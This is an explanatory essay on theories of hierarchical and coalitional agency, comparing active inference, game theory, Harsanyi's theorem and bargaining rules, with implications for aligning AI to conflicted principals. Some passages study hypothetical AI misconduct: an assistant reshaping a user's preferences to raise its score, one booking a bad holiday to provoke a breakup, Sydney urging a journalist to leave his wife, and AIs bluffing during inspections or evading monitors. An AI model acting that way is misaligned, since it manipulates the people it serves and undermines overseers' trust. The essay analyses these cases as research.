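Game theory covers agents on the same level, such as two airlines setting fares or two states building missiles, and gives exact meanings to words like "threat" and "cooperation". In its 2022 announcement, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group called this tradition "horizontal game theory" and argued that nothing equally good exists for the vertical relation between a superagent and its subagents. An economist can model a firm and an employee as two players in a game, but this model treats the firm as separate from the employee, although it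 consists of her and her colleagues.

### Influence in both directions

In a political party, influence runs upwards when members vote on the programme and downwards when the party changes its members. Existing mathematics is less able to describe the downward influence.

Kulveit's main example, in his conversation with Filan, is a cult. The group takes over decisions that its members used to make, until an observer can best predict their behavior by assuming they are carrying out the group's strategy. Most outsiders would say that something has gone wrong, but this is hard to express with utility functions, because the members approve of what they are doing and want what the group wants. Suppose a convert would once have rated her new life at 2 out of 10 and now rates it at 9. Under a theory based only on her present preferences, the conversion is a success. The number of options she would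 seriously consider isn't a good measure of her independence either, since a person with firm principles is also predictable.

Many cases are milder. A company wants its employees to be more loyal, and a team within it may compete for their loyalty. Downward influence can also benefit the parts, as when a family that works well enables each member to do more than they could alone. But the whole can weaken or fall apart if too much agency moves down to its parts. Kulveit would like a theory precise enough to state what it means for a superagent to be kind to its subagents.

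### The requirements and the candidates

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit sets three requirements for such a theory. First, wholes and parts must be the same type of mathematical object, which makes the theory scale-free. If a theory models voters as agents but the result of their vote as a contract, it can't model that result as a member of a larger group, as it would need to when a country joins an alliance. Second, the theory must be expressive enough for real situations, including conflicts between levels. Third, its objects must represent intentions. Kulveit thinks Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which divide the world into an agent and its environment, fail this requirement because they describe what an agent can do but not what it wants.

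Kulveit criticised social choice theory. Claude suggested mechanism design during their conversation and pointed out its main fault. Commenters on the 2022 announcement proposed compositional games and organisational economics, which includes principal-agent models. The candidates compare roughly as follows on the three requirements.

| Approach | Same type at every level? | Expressive enough? | Represents intentions? |
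|---|---|---|---|
| Social choice | Usually not: voters go in and a decision comes out | Mostly upward influence | Yes for voters, only partly for the result |
| Mechanism design | No: agents and rules are different types | Rules change what agents do, but rarely what they want | Yes for agents, not for the rules |
| Principal-agent economics | Partly: both sides are agents, but neither is made of the other | Good on pay and hidden information, weaker on loyalty | Yes |
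| Compositional game theory | Yes, but the type is a game | Good on linked strategic choices, weaker on wholes that change their parts | Yes for players, not for the combined game |
| Active inference | In principle | Allows goals about other levels, but weak on internal conflict | Yes, as beliefs that resist change |

The verdict on social choice is slightly harsh, because some of its procedures combine voters' rankings into a group ranking of the same kind. But a ranking doesn't include beliefs, and majority voting can produce a cycle in which the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

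Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead self-interested agents to a desired result. For example, if a seller sells a painting to the highest bidder for the amount of the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the painting is worth to them. Neither the seller nor the auction is an agent made of agents, because the seller has goals but isn't made of bidders, and the auction, though made of bidders, has no goals.

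Principal-agent economics studies how one party, such as an employer, can get another to act in its interest when it can't observe everything the other does. In 2005, George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton modelled firms that not only pay workers but also try to make them identify with the firm, which is close to Kulveit's example of loyalty. But in their model, the firm is a separate player with its own fixed aim, so the model doesn't explain how that aim arises from the people inside the firm.

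Jules Hedges and others have worked out how to combine small games into larger ones, so that the result is always another game. Kulveit asks for this kind of uniformity for agents rather than games. A game assembled from a hundred players has stable outcomes, but it has no preferences among them, as an agent would.

Kulveit told Filan that market models capture influence in both directions well, since traders set prices and prices guide traders. But he objected that traders in these models can only buy and sell. Real people also advise each other and make deals outside the market, and parts of a mind can sabotage the whole. A part with little computing power might also lose all its influence in a pure market, however much its wishes matter.

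### Active inference

Active inference comes from neuroscience, where Karl Friston is its best-known proponent. It builds on the idea that the brain constantly predicts sensory signals, so mainly the prediction errors travel up to its higher levels. Kulveit considers this idea fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists.

Explaining action in the same way is more disputed. Suppose a woman predicts that she will be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds, but her hand is empty. She can remove the error by changing her prediction or by picking up the cup. If she picks it up, her brain in effect infers which muscle positions are most likely, given that she will soon be holding the cup. Higher levels set the rough movement, and lower levels fill in the details.

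Filan objected that beliefs differ from desires because a person should change a belief that doesn't match the world, but tries to change the world when it doesn't match a desire. Active inference accounts for this with beliefs that don't change in response to evidence, confusingly called fixed priors. For example, evolution has in effect fixed a belief about body temperature. A person who gets cold can't revise that belief to match, so the error lasts until she warms up. Without fixed priors, the system would only try to make its surroundings predictable. Other goals develop from these priors through learning. Once she has learned that she wears a sweater in cold weather, expecting to wear one makes her pick it up on her way out.

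*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) describes such behaviour as minimising risk and ambiguity, and derives this from assumptions about how living things interact with the world. In a common form, the agent picks the action a with the lowest value of

G(a) = Σ Q(s | a) · ln[Q(s | a)/P(s)] + ambiguity.

Q(s | a) is the probability the agent assigns to state s if it takes action a, and P(s) is the probability of s under its fixed beliefs. The sum is the risk, which is zero when the agent's predictions exactly match its fixed beliefs. Ambiguity is how little the agent's observations would reveal about the true state, and reducing it gives the agent a reason to explore as well.

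Suppose the woman's fixed belief is that she will be warm with probability 0.9. With the sweater she expects to be warm with probability 0.9, so the risk is 0. Without it she expects to be warm with probability 0.3, and the risk is

0.3 · ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.1) ≈ 1.03.

If the ambiguity is the same either way, she takes the sweater. This calculation still uses expected utility. If ln P(s) is the utility of s, minimising risk means maximising expected utility plus a bonus for keeping outcomes uncertain. But the goal is now a probability distribution, like a belief.

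This is the main reason Kulveit favours the theory. A company's goal of having loyal employees can become a stubborn belief that they are loyal, which the company makes true with bonuses or propaganda. An employee's hopes for the company can take the same form. In the versions closest to neuroscience, predictions also flow down the hierarchy while errors flow up, so these versions already include influence in both directions.

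*refinement of active inference agency ontology* presents a framework for representing intentions more explicitly. An agent marks some states as its intended goals, reasons backwards from them, and then avoids states from which it could make no progress. This is close to what people ordinarily mean by having a plan.

Kulveit calls the theory a promising starting point but doesn't claim it already describes hierarchical agents. He compares its state to that of physics in the 1920s, when nobody was sure which versions of quantum mechanics were equivalent. He isn't sure Friston's attempt to extend it to all living things will succeed.

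### Conflict inside an active inference agent

Richard Ngo objects that active inference has no good account of strategic conflict between a single agent's goals. When parts of the agent make different predictions, the standard method averages them, giving more weight to the more confident ones. Suppose one part wants a room at 18 degrees and another wants it at 22. With equal weights, the average is 20. If the first part learns to report 14, the average drops to 18 and the first part gets what it wants, until the second part starts exaggerating too.

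Game theory easily describes this contest when the two parts are two people. Active inference, as Ngo understands it, treats the inside of an agent as cooperative and only its dealings with others as strategic. That singles out one level as special, which a scale-free theory must not do. Ngo admits that his understanding of active inference is incomplete. He also writes, in the description of his research stream at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, that existing frameworks are poor at describing agents that threaten each other, merge or model each other recursively.

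A related problem arises in going from individual agents to groups. *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré, 2024) combines active inference with game theory and finds that agents who each minimise their own expected free energy don't necessarily minimise it for the group. This is unsurprising, since people who each pursue their own interest often do badly together. But it means that a group of active inference agents isn't automatically an active inference agent, and someone still has to work out which groups are. The theory's claim to meet the first requirement is therefore weaker than its uniform notation suggests.

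### A principal whose parts disagree

The same gap appears when an AI system serves just one person. In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) describe a principal as having parts with different wants, a shared model of the world, and an aggregation rule that turns the wants into actions. They call such a principal self-unaligned and argue that "what the principal wants" then has several meanings.

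Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant to accept one of three job offers for her. One part of her wants interesting work, another wants time with her family, and a third wants to impress her old classmates. The three parts agree on what each job would be like but value the jobs differently.

| | Famous firm abroad | Famous firm's local office | Small local firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting work | 5 | 3 | 4 |
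| Family | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Impressing classmates | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Average | 5.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |

If the parts vote, the job abroad wins by two to one. If the assistant maximises their average utility, it accepts the job at the local office. But suppose the woman, after a few weeks of thought, would dismiss the wish to impress her classmates as silly and give equal weight to the other two. The small firm would then have the highest average, at 6.0, against 5.0 for the local office and 2.5 for the job abroad. So an assistant could pick any of the three jobs and be aligned with her in some sense.

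Requiring an efficient compromise doesn't help, because in all three cases any switch to another job would make at least one part worse off. The average also depends on how the parts' scales compare, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't determine. Tripling the numbers for impressing classmates would give the job abroad the highest average.

Each way of resolving the conflict can go wrong. An assistant that follows the vote will keep neglecting the family. To show how appealing to reflection can fail, Kulveit and Hadshar imagine a user who asks for help choosing a holiday with his partner. The assistant simulates years of his inner dialogue and concludes that he secretly wants to break up, so it books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel. Even if the prediction is right, the assistant has made a decision that he hadn't yet made himself.

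The shared model of the world is also a simplification. Andrew Critch proved that if the parties have different beliefs, an efficient policy must over time favour the one whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. Suppose two parts start with equal influence, and each day the first assigns probability 0.8 to what then happens, while the second assigns it 0.4. After ten days the first part has 1,024 times the influence of the second. Kulveit and Hadshar find this somewhat cruel, since a part can lose influence because it forecasts badly, however much its wishes matter.

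Kulveit and Hadshar also reinterpret Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that urged a journalist to leave his wife. He presumably wanted to stay married, but he also wanted a sensational story, and he got one. Part of Microsoft may have wanted the publicity. They argue that if developers leave the meaning of "aligned with" open, somebody can describe almost any behaviour as aligned. They don't claim that Sydney was well aligned.

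A commenter on their essay proposed a simpler approach: an AI should do what people say and avoid damage, without guessing at their values. This seems sensible for the job offers, because the assistant can point out the conflict and ask her to choose. It works less well for an assistant that makes hundreds of small decisions a day, or one that can sway her choice by the order it presents the jobs in. Another commenter replied that even "damage" becomes hard to define in unfamiliar cases, such as copying a mind into a computer.

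### An incentive to simplify the principal

An assistant that serves a divided person can improve its results by making the person less divided. In 2022, the Prague group warned that an apparently well-aligned AI would probably do this to achieve its goal.

In the case of the job offers, for example, suppose the assistant's score is the average satisfaction of whichever parts the woman still has. If she stays as she is, its best score is 6.0, with the job at the local office. If it gets her to stop caring about her family, the job abroad gives her two remaining parts an average of 7.5. Ending her interest in the work itself can also bring the score to 7.5. But if the assistant helps her give up the wish to impress her classmates, which is the only change she would endorse, its score stays at 6.0. So the assistant has a reason to change her, but in this case not in the way she would want.

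This can happen without the assistant lying or disobeying. Kulveit and Hadshar give the example of a user who asks for help being more productive. Friends, sport and art compete with work for the user's attention, so an assistant that weakens these interests has done what it was asked. Forbidding the assistant to change people's preferences would also rule out useful advice, which changes preferences too. It is hard to say which changes are acceptable, and Kulveit hopes that a theory of hierarchical agency would supply the terms for doing so.

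Yudkowsky's older proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, addresses the same difficulty by having the AI do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Kulveit thinks this is aimed at the right problem, but he told Filan that it has no equations. He also does not expect that developers can leave the problem to future AI assistants, because greater intelligence may amplify some of a person's wishes much more than others. For example, values that are easy to compute might gain at the expense of subtle ones.

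### Whether to look for a single formalism

One commenter on the 2022 announcement pointed out that organisational economics already includes much game theory about firms and their employees, managers and contractors. Economists have not found simple solutions, perhaps because the phenomena are complex. The group had acknowledged in a footnote that economics, sociology, political science and evolutionary biology offer partial answers.

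Kulveit answers with an analogy to game theory, which unified knowledge about conflict that had been scattered across books on war, gambling and ethics. Few people would have expected mathematics to do this. Claude Shannon similarly gave information a mathematical theory. These cases show that vague concepts sometimes have a simple theory behind them, but people remember the successes and forget the concepts for which no such theory was found. Economists have also had game theory for some eighty years, so it is less likely that an easy result remains undiscovered. But most of them were trying to explain wages and contracts, which did not require treating a firm and its employees as the same type of object.

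A commenter on *Hierarchical Agency* objected more broadly that researchers in economics, politics and psychology understand complex systems by combining many partial tools, and that alignment researchers are too attached to formal mathematics. This objection gets some support from *a phylogeny of agents*, which suggests that different fields model agents differently because they are trying to explain different things, and that a fully automated firm could be aligned under one model and misaligned under another.

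Kulveit replied that alignment needs a specification, not only an understanding. A developer can train a model to reduce a precisely defined measure of surprise, or tell it in English to be less surprised by what it reads. The English instruction works while training is light. Under heavy optimisation, the model will probably drift towards something that satisfies its learned concept of "surprising" but that nobody wanted. The same would happen with an instruction to "treat the user's conflicting wishes fairly".

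This is a good reason to want precision, but it doesn't show that one formalism must cover cells, companies and minds. A formula can also describe the wrong thing precisely. A commenter on the 2022 announcement preferred to design specific rules for situations where some of the players are AIs, which could produce usable specifications much sooner than a general theory.

The commenter on *Hierarchical Agency* also asked whether the key question is simply whether the agents at the top of the hierarchy are aligned. Kulveit answered that "top" in his sense doesn't mean most powerful, as the tea society illustrates. That clears up a misunderstanding, but the commenter could ask the same question about the most powerful system. A better reply is that even a single all-powerful AI has to be aligned with a person, a company or a country, each of which will have internal conflicts. The objection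 still has some force if the AI has only narrow tasks and always lets people correct it, because it then has fewer of their conflicts to settle.

### Published work since 2024

In May 2024, Kulveit told Filan that his group was close to finishing a paper on agents with limited reasoning power, loosely inspired by active inference. He considers these limits a key part of the problem, because a balance between parts may shift when the parts become smarter. That year, David Hyland, Kulveit and six colleagues presented *Free-energy equilibria* at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. According to its subtitle, the paper takes steps towards a theory of interactions between boundedly rational agents, which sounds more like an improvement to horizontal game theory than a vertical theory. *Body-Reservoir Governance in Repeated Games* (2026), which cites it, is also on a horizontal subject.

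*Hierarchical Agency* came out that November and ended with "To be continued", but the group does not appear to have published a formalism for hierarchical agency since. Kulveit's best-known later paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, does not use one. No approach in the comparison above meets all three requirements. A newer model that combines subagents by logarithmic pooling gives wholes and parts the same type, but that alone doesn't explain how a cult changes its members.

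## Agents as coalitions instead of single utility maximisers

Richard Ngo argues that active inference has no account of strategy inside an agent. He also thinks the theory of expected-utility maximisers gives a poor account of what two of them become if they join together, although game theorists can describe how they threaten, trade or bargain. His 2025 proposal, coalitional agency, is meant to give a better account of how agents combine.

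### From Harsanyi's theorem to coalitions

Ngo expects one theory of agency to hold at every scale, from the parts of a mind to people, companies and countries, because he sees so many similarities between them. For the same reason, he writes in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve alignment research.

If expected-utility maximisation is the right theory of individual agents, this premise implies that a competent group should be an expected-utility maximiser too. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 what the group's utility function would have to be. He assumed that every member's preferences over gambles satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, that the group's preferences satisfy them as well, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. Everyone also uses the same probabilities. Apart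 from a constant, the group's utility function is then a weighted sum of the members' functions:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

If the group also prefers whatever all its members prefer, none of the weights has to be negative.

In the proof, the group's utility can depend only on its members' utilities, because the group is indifferent whenever they all are. A coin toss between two outcomes is worth the average of their values, both to each member and to the group, and only a weighted sum of the members' utilities is consistent with this. The theorem does not specify the weights.

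Ngo's next premise is that a weighted sum can't protect each member's interests. For example, the members might want their joint agent to treat them fairly, but the sum can't include a value that none of them held separately. He concludes that capable agents would rather agree on a procedure that leaves each of them some control over later decisions.

### Ten cakes

Ngo's example has two agents, Alice and Bob, who each value cake in proportion to the amount they get. Suppose there are ten cakes and Alice receives a of them. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the merged agent maximises

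0.6a + 0.4(10 − a) = 4 + 0.2a,

which is largest at a = 10. Alice gets everything, as she would with weights of 0.501 and 0.499. With equal weights the sum is 5 whatever a is, so the merged agent has no reason to prefer an even split to any other, and a tiny bribe could persuade it to give all of Bob's cakes to Alice.

Much of this comes from the assumption that the tenth cake is worth as much as the first. Suppose instead that each agent's utility is the square root of its number of cakes. The merged agent then maximises 0.6√a + 0.4√(10 − a), which is largest when

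a/(10 − a) = (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25.

The same weights now give Alice about 6.9 cakes and Bob about 3.1. Equal weights give them five each, and a small change in the weights changes the split only slightly. A weighted sum can therefore divide things sensibly among members with diminishing returns, even though it has no term for fairness.

One commenter argued that even the linear case is less bad than it looks, because an agent with truly linear utility is as happy with a 50% chance of ten cakes as with five for certain. Suppose that on half of all days the pair's budget buys 12 cakes for Alice or 8 for Bob, and on the other days it buys 8 for Alice or 12 for Bob. If they split the money equally every day, each gets an average of 5 cakes a day. If the merged agent spends the whole budget each day on the person whose cakes are cheaper, each gets an average of 6.

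Ngo accepted this, but replied that such a deal fails if the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Each side can gain by misreporting what its cakes cost. A member who learns that it will get nothing more will want to leave. An ally of Alice's might also sell the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, so that Bob's money would go towards feeding her.

With diminishing returns, the weighted sum is usually less unfair than the example suggests, but it still rewards exaggeration, and Ngo's case depends mainly on that. If both utilities are square roots and the weights are equal, Alice gets five of the ten cakes. If she convinces the merged agent that she gets 1.5 times as much utility from cake as she really does, it will maximise 1.5√a + √(10 − a), where a is the number of cakes she gets, and give her 6.9.

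### Fairness and the independence axiom

Now suppose there is only one cake and nobody can cut it. Alice and Bob might want to toss a coin. But an expected-utility maximiser can never prefer the toss to both of its outcomes, because the toss's value is the average of the two outcomes' values. This follows from the independence axiom, the von Neumann–Morgenstern condition that mixing the same third gamble into two others never reverses the preference between them. The economist Peter Diamond made this objection to Harsanyi in 1967.

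Scott Garrabrant rejects the axiom. He argues that rational agents should be able to lock in values such as fairness through earlier agreements, or even hypothetical ones. Nash bargaining is a rule of this kind. It picks the option with the highest product of the members' expected gains. If the cake is worth 1 to whoever gets it, giving it to either Alice or Bob has a product of 1 × 0 = 0. The toss has a product of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the pair prefers it to either outcome.

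Once the coin has landed and Alice has won, giving her the cake has a product of 0, while tossing again has a product of 0.25. Under the same rule, the pair should toss again, and would have to do so after every toss. For anyone to eat the cake, the pair has to treat the first result as binding, which is why Garrabrant relies on earlier agreements. But as Ngo points out, Bob has an incentive to break the agreement. Giving up the independence axiom therefore allows for fairness only among agents who can commit themselves.

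Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, had reached a similar conclusion on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. He imagined one AI that scores 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and another that wants the same for staples. An AI that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed. If the chances were 90% for paperclips and 89% for staples, it would make only paperclips, so the staple AI would never agree to merge. Dai inferred that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational one but agree to merge into an "irrational" one.

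A commenter proposed tossing a trusted coin and then building an AI with the winner's utility function. That AI would be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, so only the act of merging would depart from the standard theory. This works well if neither side can back out after the toss.

### Rules that members have reason to follow

Ngo argues that agents who can't guarantee each other's honesty will look for an incentive-compatible procedure, meaning one that each member does best by following. His best-known example is "I cut, you choose". Alice cuts the cake evenly because Bob would take the bigger piece, so neither has to trust the other. Members could also take charge of one kind of decision each, draw lots to choose who decides, vote between two options, or let one member pick which other member decides.

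Ngo thinks a coalition's members would bargain over rules for making decisions and not directly over outcomes, because nobody can list every decision they will face. A couple can't plan for every school, job and illness of the next thirty years, but they can agree on how to decide what to do when these come up.

These rules are less secure than the term suggests. Suppose a cake is half chocolate and half vanilla. Alice likes both equally and knows that Bob cares only about chocolate. She can put slightly more than half of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the first piece, and Alice gets nearly three quarters of the cake. The rule still protects Bob, because he gets at least half of what he values, but Alice gains by using what she knows about him.

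In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if three or more options can win, every voting rule without an element of chance either lets one voter decide or sometimes rewards a dishonest vote. Ngo acknowledges that incentive-compatible procedures are hard to design. He also points out that a procedure may have no beliefs or goals of its own, since it only turns the group members' beliefs and goals into a decision. A group that decides this way might not count as an agent by Kulveit's test.

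### A market, an auction and a vote

Ngo starts again from an active inference agent to recover beliefs and goals for the whole. He defines a subagent as a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals within that agent. A subagent can be as small as someone's attitude to a single object or as large as an ideology. Averaging the subagents' predictions rewards exaggeration, so Ngo would replace averaging with three mechanisms.

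He proposes a prediction market for beliefs about the world. Suppose a share that pays 1 if it rains costs 0.6. A subagent that thinks rain is 80% likely expects to gain 0.2 on each share it buys, and its buying pushes the price up. A subagent that trades against its own beliefs expects to lose. Subagents can also specialise in what they know and profit by correcting inconsistent prices, such as a higher price for "rain and wind" than for "rain".

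A market works less well for choosing actions than for making predictions, because the parts of a plan have to fit together. Someone predicting a holiday can profit from any part of the prediction, but someone planning one needs flights, a hotel and time off work that match. Ngo therefore suggests an auction in which subagents bid for the right to carry out a whole plan and receive its reward. He takes the idea from BRIA, a theory of agents with limited computing power. A subagent that expects a reward of 7 loses by paying more than 7, so it has little reason to oversell its plan. A commenter objected that it might still overbid to mislead its rivals and profit later.

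Values are harder to combine, because no later event shows which were correct. Ngo proposes random-ballot voting, in which each subagent votes for its favourite option and each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. He takes this from Toby Newberry and Toby Ord's model of moral uncertainty as a parliament. The vote produces a probability distribution over outcomes, the form that goals take in active inference, so the agent can judge a plan by how far its expected results differ from that distribution.

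Random ballots also encourage compromise. Suppose two subagents each have half the votes, and each values its own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a third option at 0.8. If both vote for their favourites, each expects 0.5. If they agree to vote for the third option instead, each gets 0.8. But if only one keeps the agreement, the other expects 0.9, so each does better by breaking it. Ngo notes that members also have an incentive to start from extreme positions to win concessions.

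So the coalition needs enforceable promises, which Alice and Bob also lacked. In his earlier essay *Coalitional agency*, Ngo acknowledges that it is unclear what would make agreements between subagents binding without outside enforcement. He suggests that an agent that breaks its earlier self's commitments gives its later self reason to do the same, so keeping them may be in everyone's interest. He leaves open whether a convention of keeping them exists.

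Ngo's *coalitional agency hypothesis* is that utility maximisers that bargained over decision procedures would often arrive at something like this combination of markets, auctions and votes. The market's prices would be the coalition's beliefs, and the result of the vote would be its goals. He calls the work vague and tentative, and the theorems he later published with Lee and Kondor are about a simpler way of combining subagents.

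Ngo's main evidence is a theorem from *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), under which influence shifts towards the party with the more accurate beliefs. The parties in effect bet their influence on their disagreements, so Ngo reads the result as a sign that bargaining leads to prediction markets. The result also limits where Harsanyi's theorem applies, because parties with different beliefs don't settle on fixed weights. But Critch considers players who have common knowledge of their situation and build a machine to act for them, while Ngo argues for coalitions because agents often can't trust each other that far. The result also fits poorly with *Coalitional agency*, in which even "dumb" subagents can keep the influence they locked in early, because a subagent that forecasts badly would gradually lose its influence under Critch's rule.

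### The Pareto frontier

A commenter rejected Ngo's main conclusion, arguing that if two AIs merge rationally, the result should lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where neither can gain unless the other loses. Otherwise they could have found a merger that was better for both. Every point on the frontier maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, so a rational merger should produce an expected-utility maximiser after all.

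The cakes show why. With square-root utilities, Alice's utility u_A and Bob's utility u_B satisfy

u_A² + u_B² = 10,

so the frontier is a quarter of a circle. A straight line touches the circle at each point, and the slope of the line gives the weights for which that point is best. With linear utilities the frontier is itself a straight line, u_A + u_B = 10. Equal weights then fit every point on it, and any other weights pick out one end. The commenter proposed a coin toss for such flat stretches, but expected realistic agents to have curved frontiers, where they wouldn't need one.

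Ngo replied that agents often can't reach the Pareto frontier. If each partner in a marriage makes some of the decisions, and they can't always talk first, some of their choices will clash. They could avoid this if one partner decided everything and gave full weight to the other's wishes. Few people would accept that arrangement, because the partner with all the power would no longer need to consider the other's wishes. Ngo thinks countries likewise put up with the inefficiencies of democratic competition because they don't trust anyone enough to do without it. In his view, agents need a standard of rationality other than Pareto optimality when they can build a joint decision-maker only out of themselves.

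A result in economics supports his claim that mistrust causes losses. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether a trade is worthwhile, no voluntary and self-financing rule can ensure that they make every worthwhile trade and no others.

But a weaker form of the objection still holds. Among the rules they can trust, the members would still want one that no other beats for everybody. If they can also choose between rules by lottery, the geometry of the frontier applies again, and the rule they pick maximises a weighted sum of their expected utilities among the rules they can trust. The weighted sum then explains why the group adopted its rules, although its later decisions may not appear to maximise anything.

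### Building a successor together

Dai thought AIs may have ways to solve the problem of trust that married couples and countries lack. In *trade or merge?* (2008), he compared AIs with companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, while companies that merge have to monitor the people who run the merged firm. Two AIs could avoid all these tasks by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utilities and transferring their assets to it. They would need to check the new AI only once, while building it, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. He suggested that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one this way.

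He later called the method *secure joint construction* and credited Tim Freeman with the underlying idea, that an AI can prove what code it runs by letting another AI watch as a replacement is built. Neither side has to risk handing over its assets first, because they can program the successor to act only for the first AI if the second withholds its assets, and vice versa.

Ngo answered that this works only if each AI's code contains an explicit utility function, which the builders could copy and combine. If the AI is a neural network that nobody can interpret, watching it being built doesn't reveal its goals. Even an explicit function could be the product of a bluff. For example, Alice might claim that she gets very angry without cake, then change herself to make the claim true, pass the inspection and get more cake.

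Dai replied that a superintelligent AI could probably infer another AI's original goals from its history, such as its training records. Ngo doubted this, because as AIs get better at detecting deception they also get better at deceiving. Another commenter thought AIs could learn to reveal their internals to each other in a way both could verify, and would do so because honesty would allow a better deal. Researchers can't settle this yet, because it depends on how well anyone will be able to read a neural network's goals. If AIs learn to do this reliably, Ngo's reply to the Pareto objection would be much weaker.

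Even with verification, the AIs would still have to agree on the weights. A discussion of Dai's proposal showed this with a game in which each player names a joint plan and a fallback. If the plans match, the players carry them out. Almost any outcome can be stable, as long as each player gets at least what it could have secured alone. So joint construction makes agreements enforceable but doesn't determine which one the players will reach.

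If simple utility functions are easy to merge, agents with complicated values may face pressure to simplify them. One commenter feared that people, or AIs aligned with them, would do this to join a winning coalition or defend against one before they understood what they wanted. Ngo took this seriously. Companies merge easily partly because they can treat shareholder value as their goal, and royal marriages could unite countries because a dynasty's interests stood in for its subjects' interests. He hoped that agents would coordinate against such pressure, since few want simpler goals, and that the universe would have enough resources to satisfy many values. Another commenter, who valued resources roughly linearly, was not persuaded by the last point.

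### Whether coalitions collapse into rule by one member

The critic Cole objected that coalitions are unstable even if their members want to keep them. Cole thinks that selection turns the members of any tight coalition into parts of a machine with one purpose. The Portuguese man o' war, for example, is a colony of specialised organisms, but it moves and hunts so much like a single animal that people mistake it for a jellyfish. Subagents that bargain might also choose a leader at random, which would return them to expected-utility maximisation.

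Ngo answered that a random leader is far from the Pareto frontier. Whether this is true again depends on diminishing returns. If two members have square-root utilities and share ten cakes, a random leader who keeps everything gives each an expected utility of about 1.58 (√10/2), while an even split gives each about 2.24 (√5). With linear utilities, both arrangements give 5. Ngo also thinks that countries that fall into dictatorship tend to be overtaken by those that don't. A commenter replied that this may hold only while rulers need people's labour, which is also the concern in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

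Cole's other objection was that some useful agents have no subagents. A basic chess program searches through possible moves and scores positions with a fixed formula, so its beliefs and goals are cleanly separate. Ngo accepts that the division into subagents stops at some point. A subagent that picks up a cup works for about a second, and he is willing to describe it as maximising a small utility function, with 1 for success, 0 for failure and −10 for knocking the cup over.

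Ngo expects coalitions to matter for agents that keep forming new concepts. Suppose one part of such an agent produces a clever plan using concepts that another part doesn't share. The second part can't refute the plan, but its experience suggests that the plan will fail. Ngo thinks that forcing both parts to use a single set of concepts would lose that warning. An agent that could foresee everything would not need the warning, and Ngo agrees that coalitions and ideal maximisers converge at that limit. This is a reasonable case for keeping several models of the world, but Cole reasonably replies that an agent can consult several models without letting them compete for control.

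Cole also appealed to machine learning, where he thought the benefits of mixture-of-experts models didn't justify their drawbacks. Many leading open models now use the design, which weakens his example. The example doesn't support Ngo either, because the "experts" are blocks of a network that a routing component switches on and off, and nobody has shown that they pursue aims of their own.

### What differs between scales

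Another commenter doubted the premise that agency works the same way at every scale, because in several cases one scale seems to be special. The organs of an animal live or die together, so evolution strongly favours cooperation among them, while separate animals can prosper at each other's expense. Human groups need a bureaucracy once they are too large for everyone to know each other. Developers mostly train a language model as a single unit.

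The boundary is less sharp than this suggests, because parts of one body can compete too. Some genes in mice, for example, get into far more than half of a male's successful sperm even though they harm animals that carry two copies. A defender of the scale-free view could say that the same laws apply everywhere and only the overlap of interests varies. But if that overlap accounts for most of the difference between a liver and a trade union, a theory that requires measuring it case by case will predict little by itself.

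### Coalitional and hierarchical agency

Ngo and Kulveit both want a scale-free theory, but their terms are not interchangeable. "Hierarchical agency" describes any situation in which agents make up a larger agent, however the whole and its parts treat each other, so it covers Kulveit's example of the cult.

Ngo's "coalitional agency" is a claim about which agents hold together and work well. His coalitions depend on rules that the members have reason to accept, so a tyranny is hierarchical but not much of a coalition. Cults are a problem for this view because their members do accept the rules after the group has changed what they want. Theories based on bargaining usually take the bargainers' preferences as given, while Kulveit asks how the group changes those preferences.

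Ngo doesn't insist that every coalition grows by merging smaller agents. A follow-up comment on *Coalitional agency* credits Garrabrant with separating the idea that an agent has some obligation to respect the interests of existing agents from the idea that large agents grow from the bottom up. The comment mainly defends the first idea. A company that creates a new department from above could therefore still be a coalition if it respects the interests of its existing departments.

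*Coalitional agency* also suggests that if a model contained one subagent aligned with people and others that were not, the aligned one might gain influence because it could warn the developers about the others, even if it never did. Monitoring could then improve a model's behaviour even if the model was able to evade it. This would require subagents that understand their situation and bargain over it, which the essay acknowledges is more speculative than attributing such awareness to a whole AI.

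## A probabilistic model of subagents and what it proves

Ngo has also helped prove theorems about a much simpler kind of group than his coalitions. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. They multiply the members' distributions together to get the group's distribution, so a group is the same kind of object as its members, as Kulveit asked of a scale-free theory. The work first appeared in 2025, then at ICML in 2026.

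### Agents as probability distributions

For a language model, an outcome is the next token, a word or part of a word. The model gives each possible token a probability and writes by sampling from those probabilities, so its predictions are also its behaviour. Lee and colleagues extend this to agents in general by treating goals as predictions, as active inference does.

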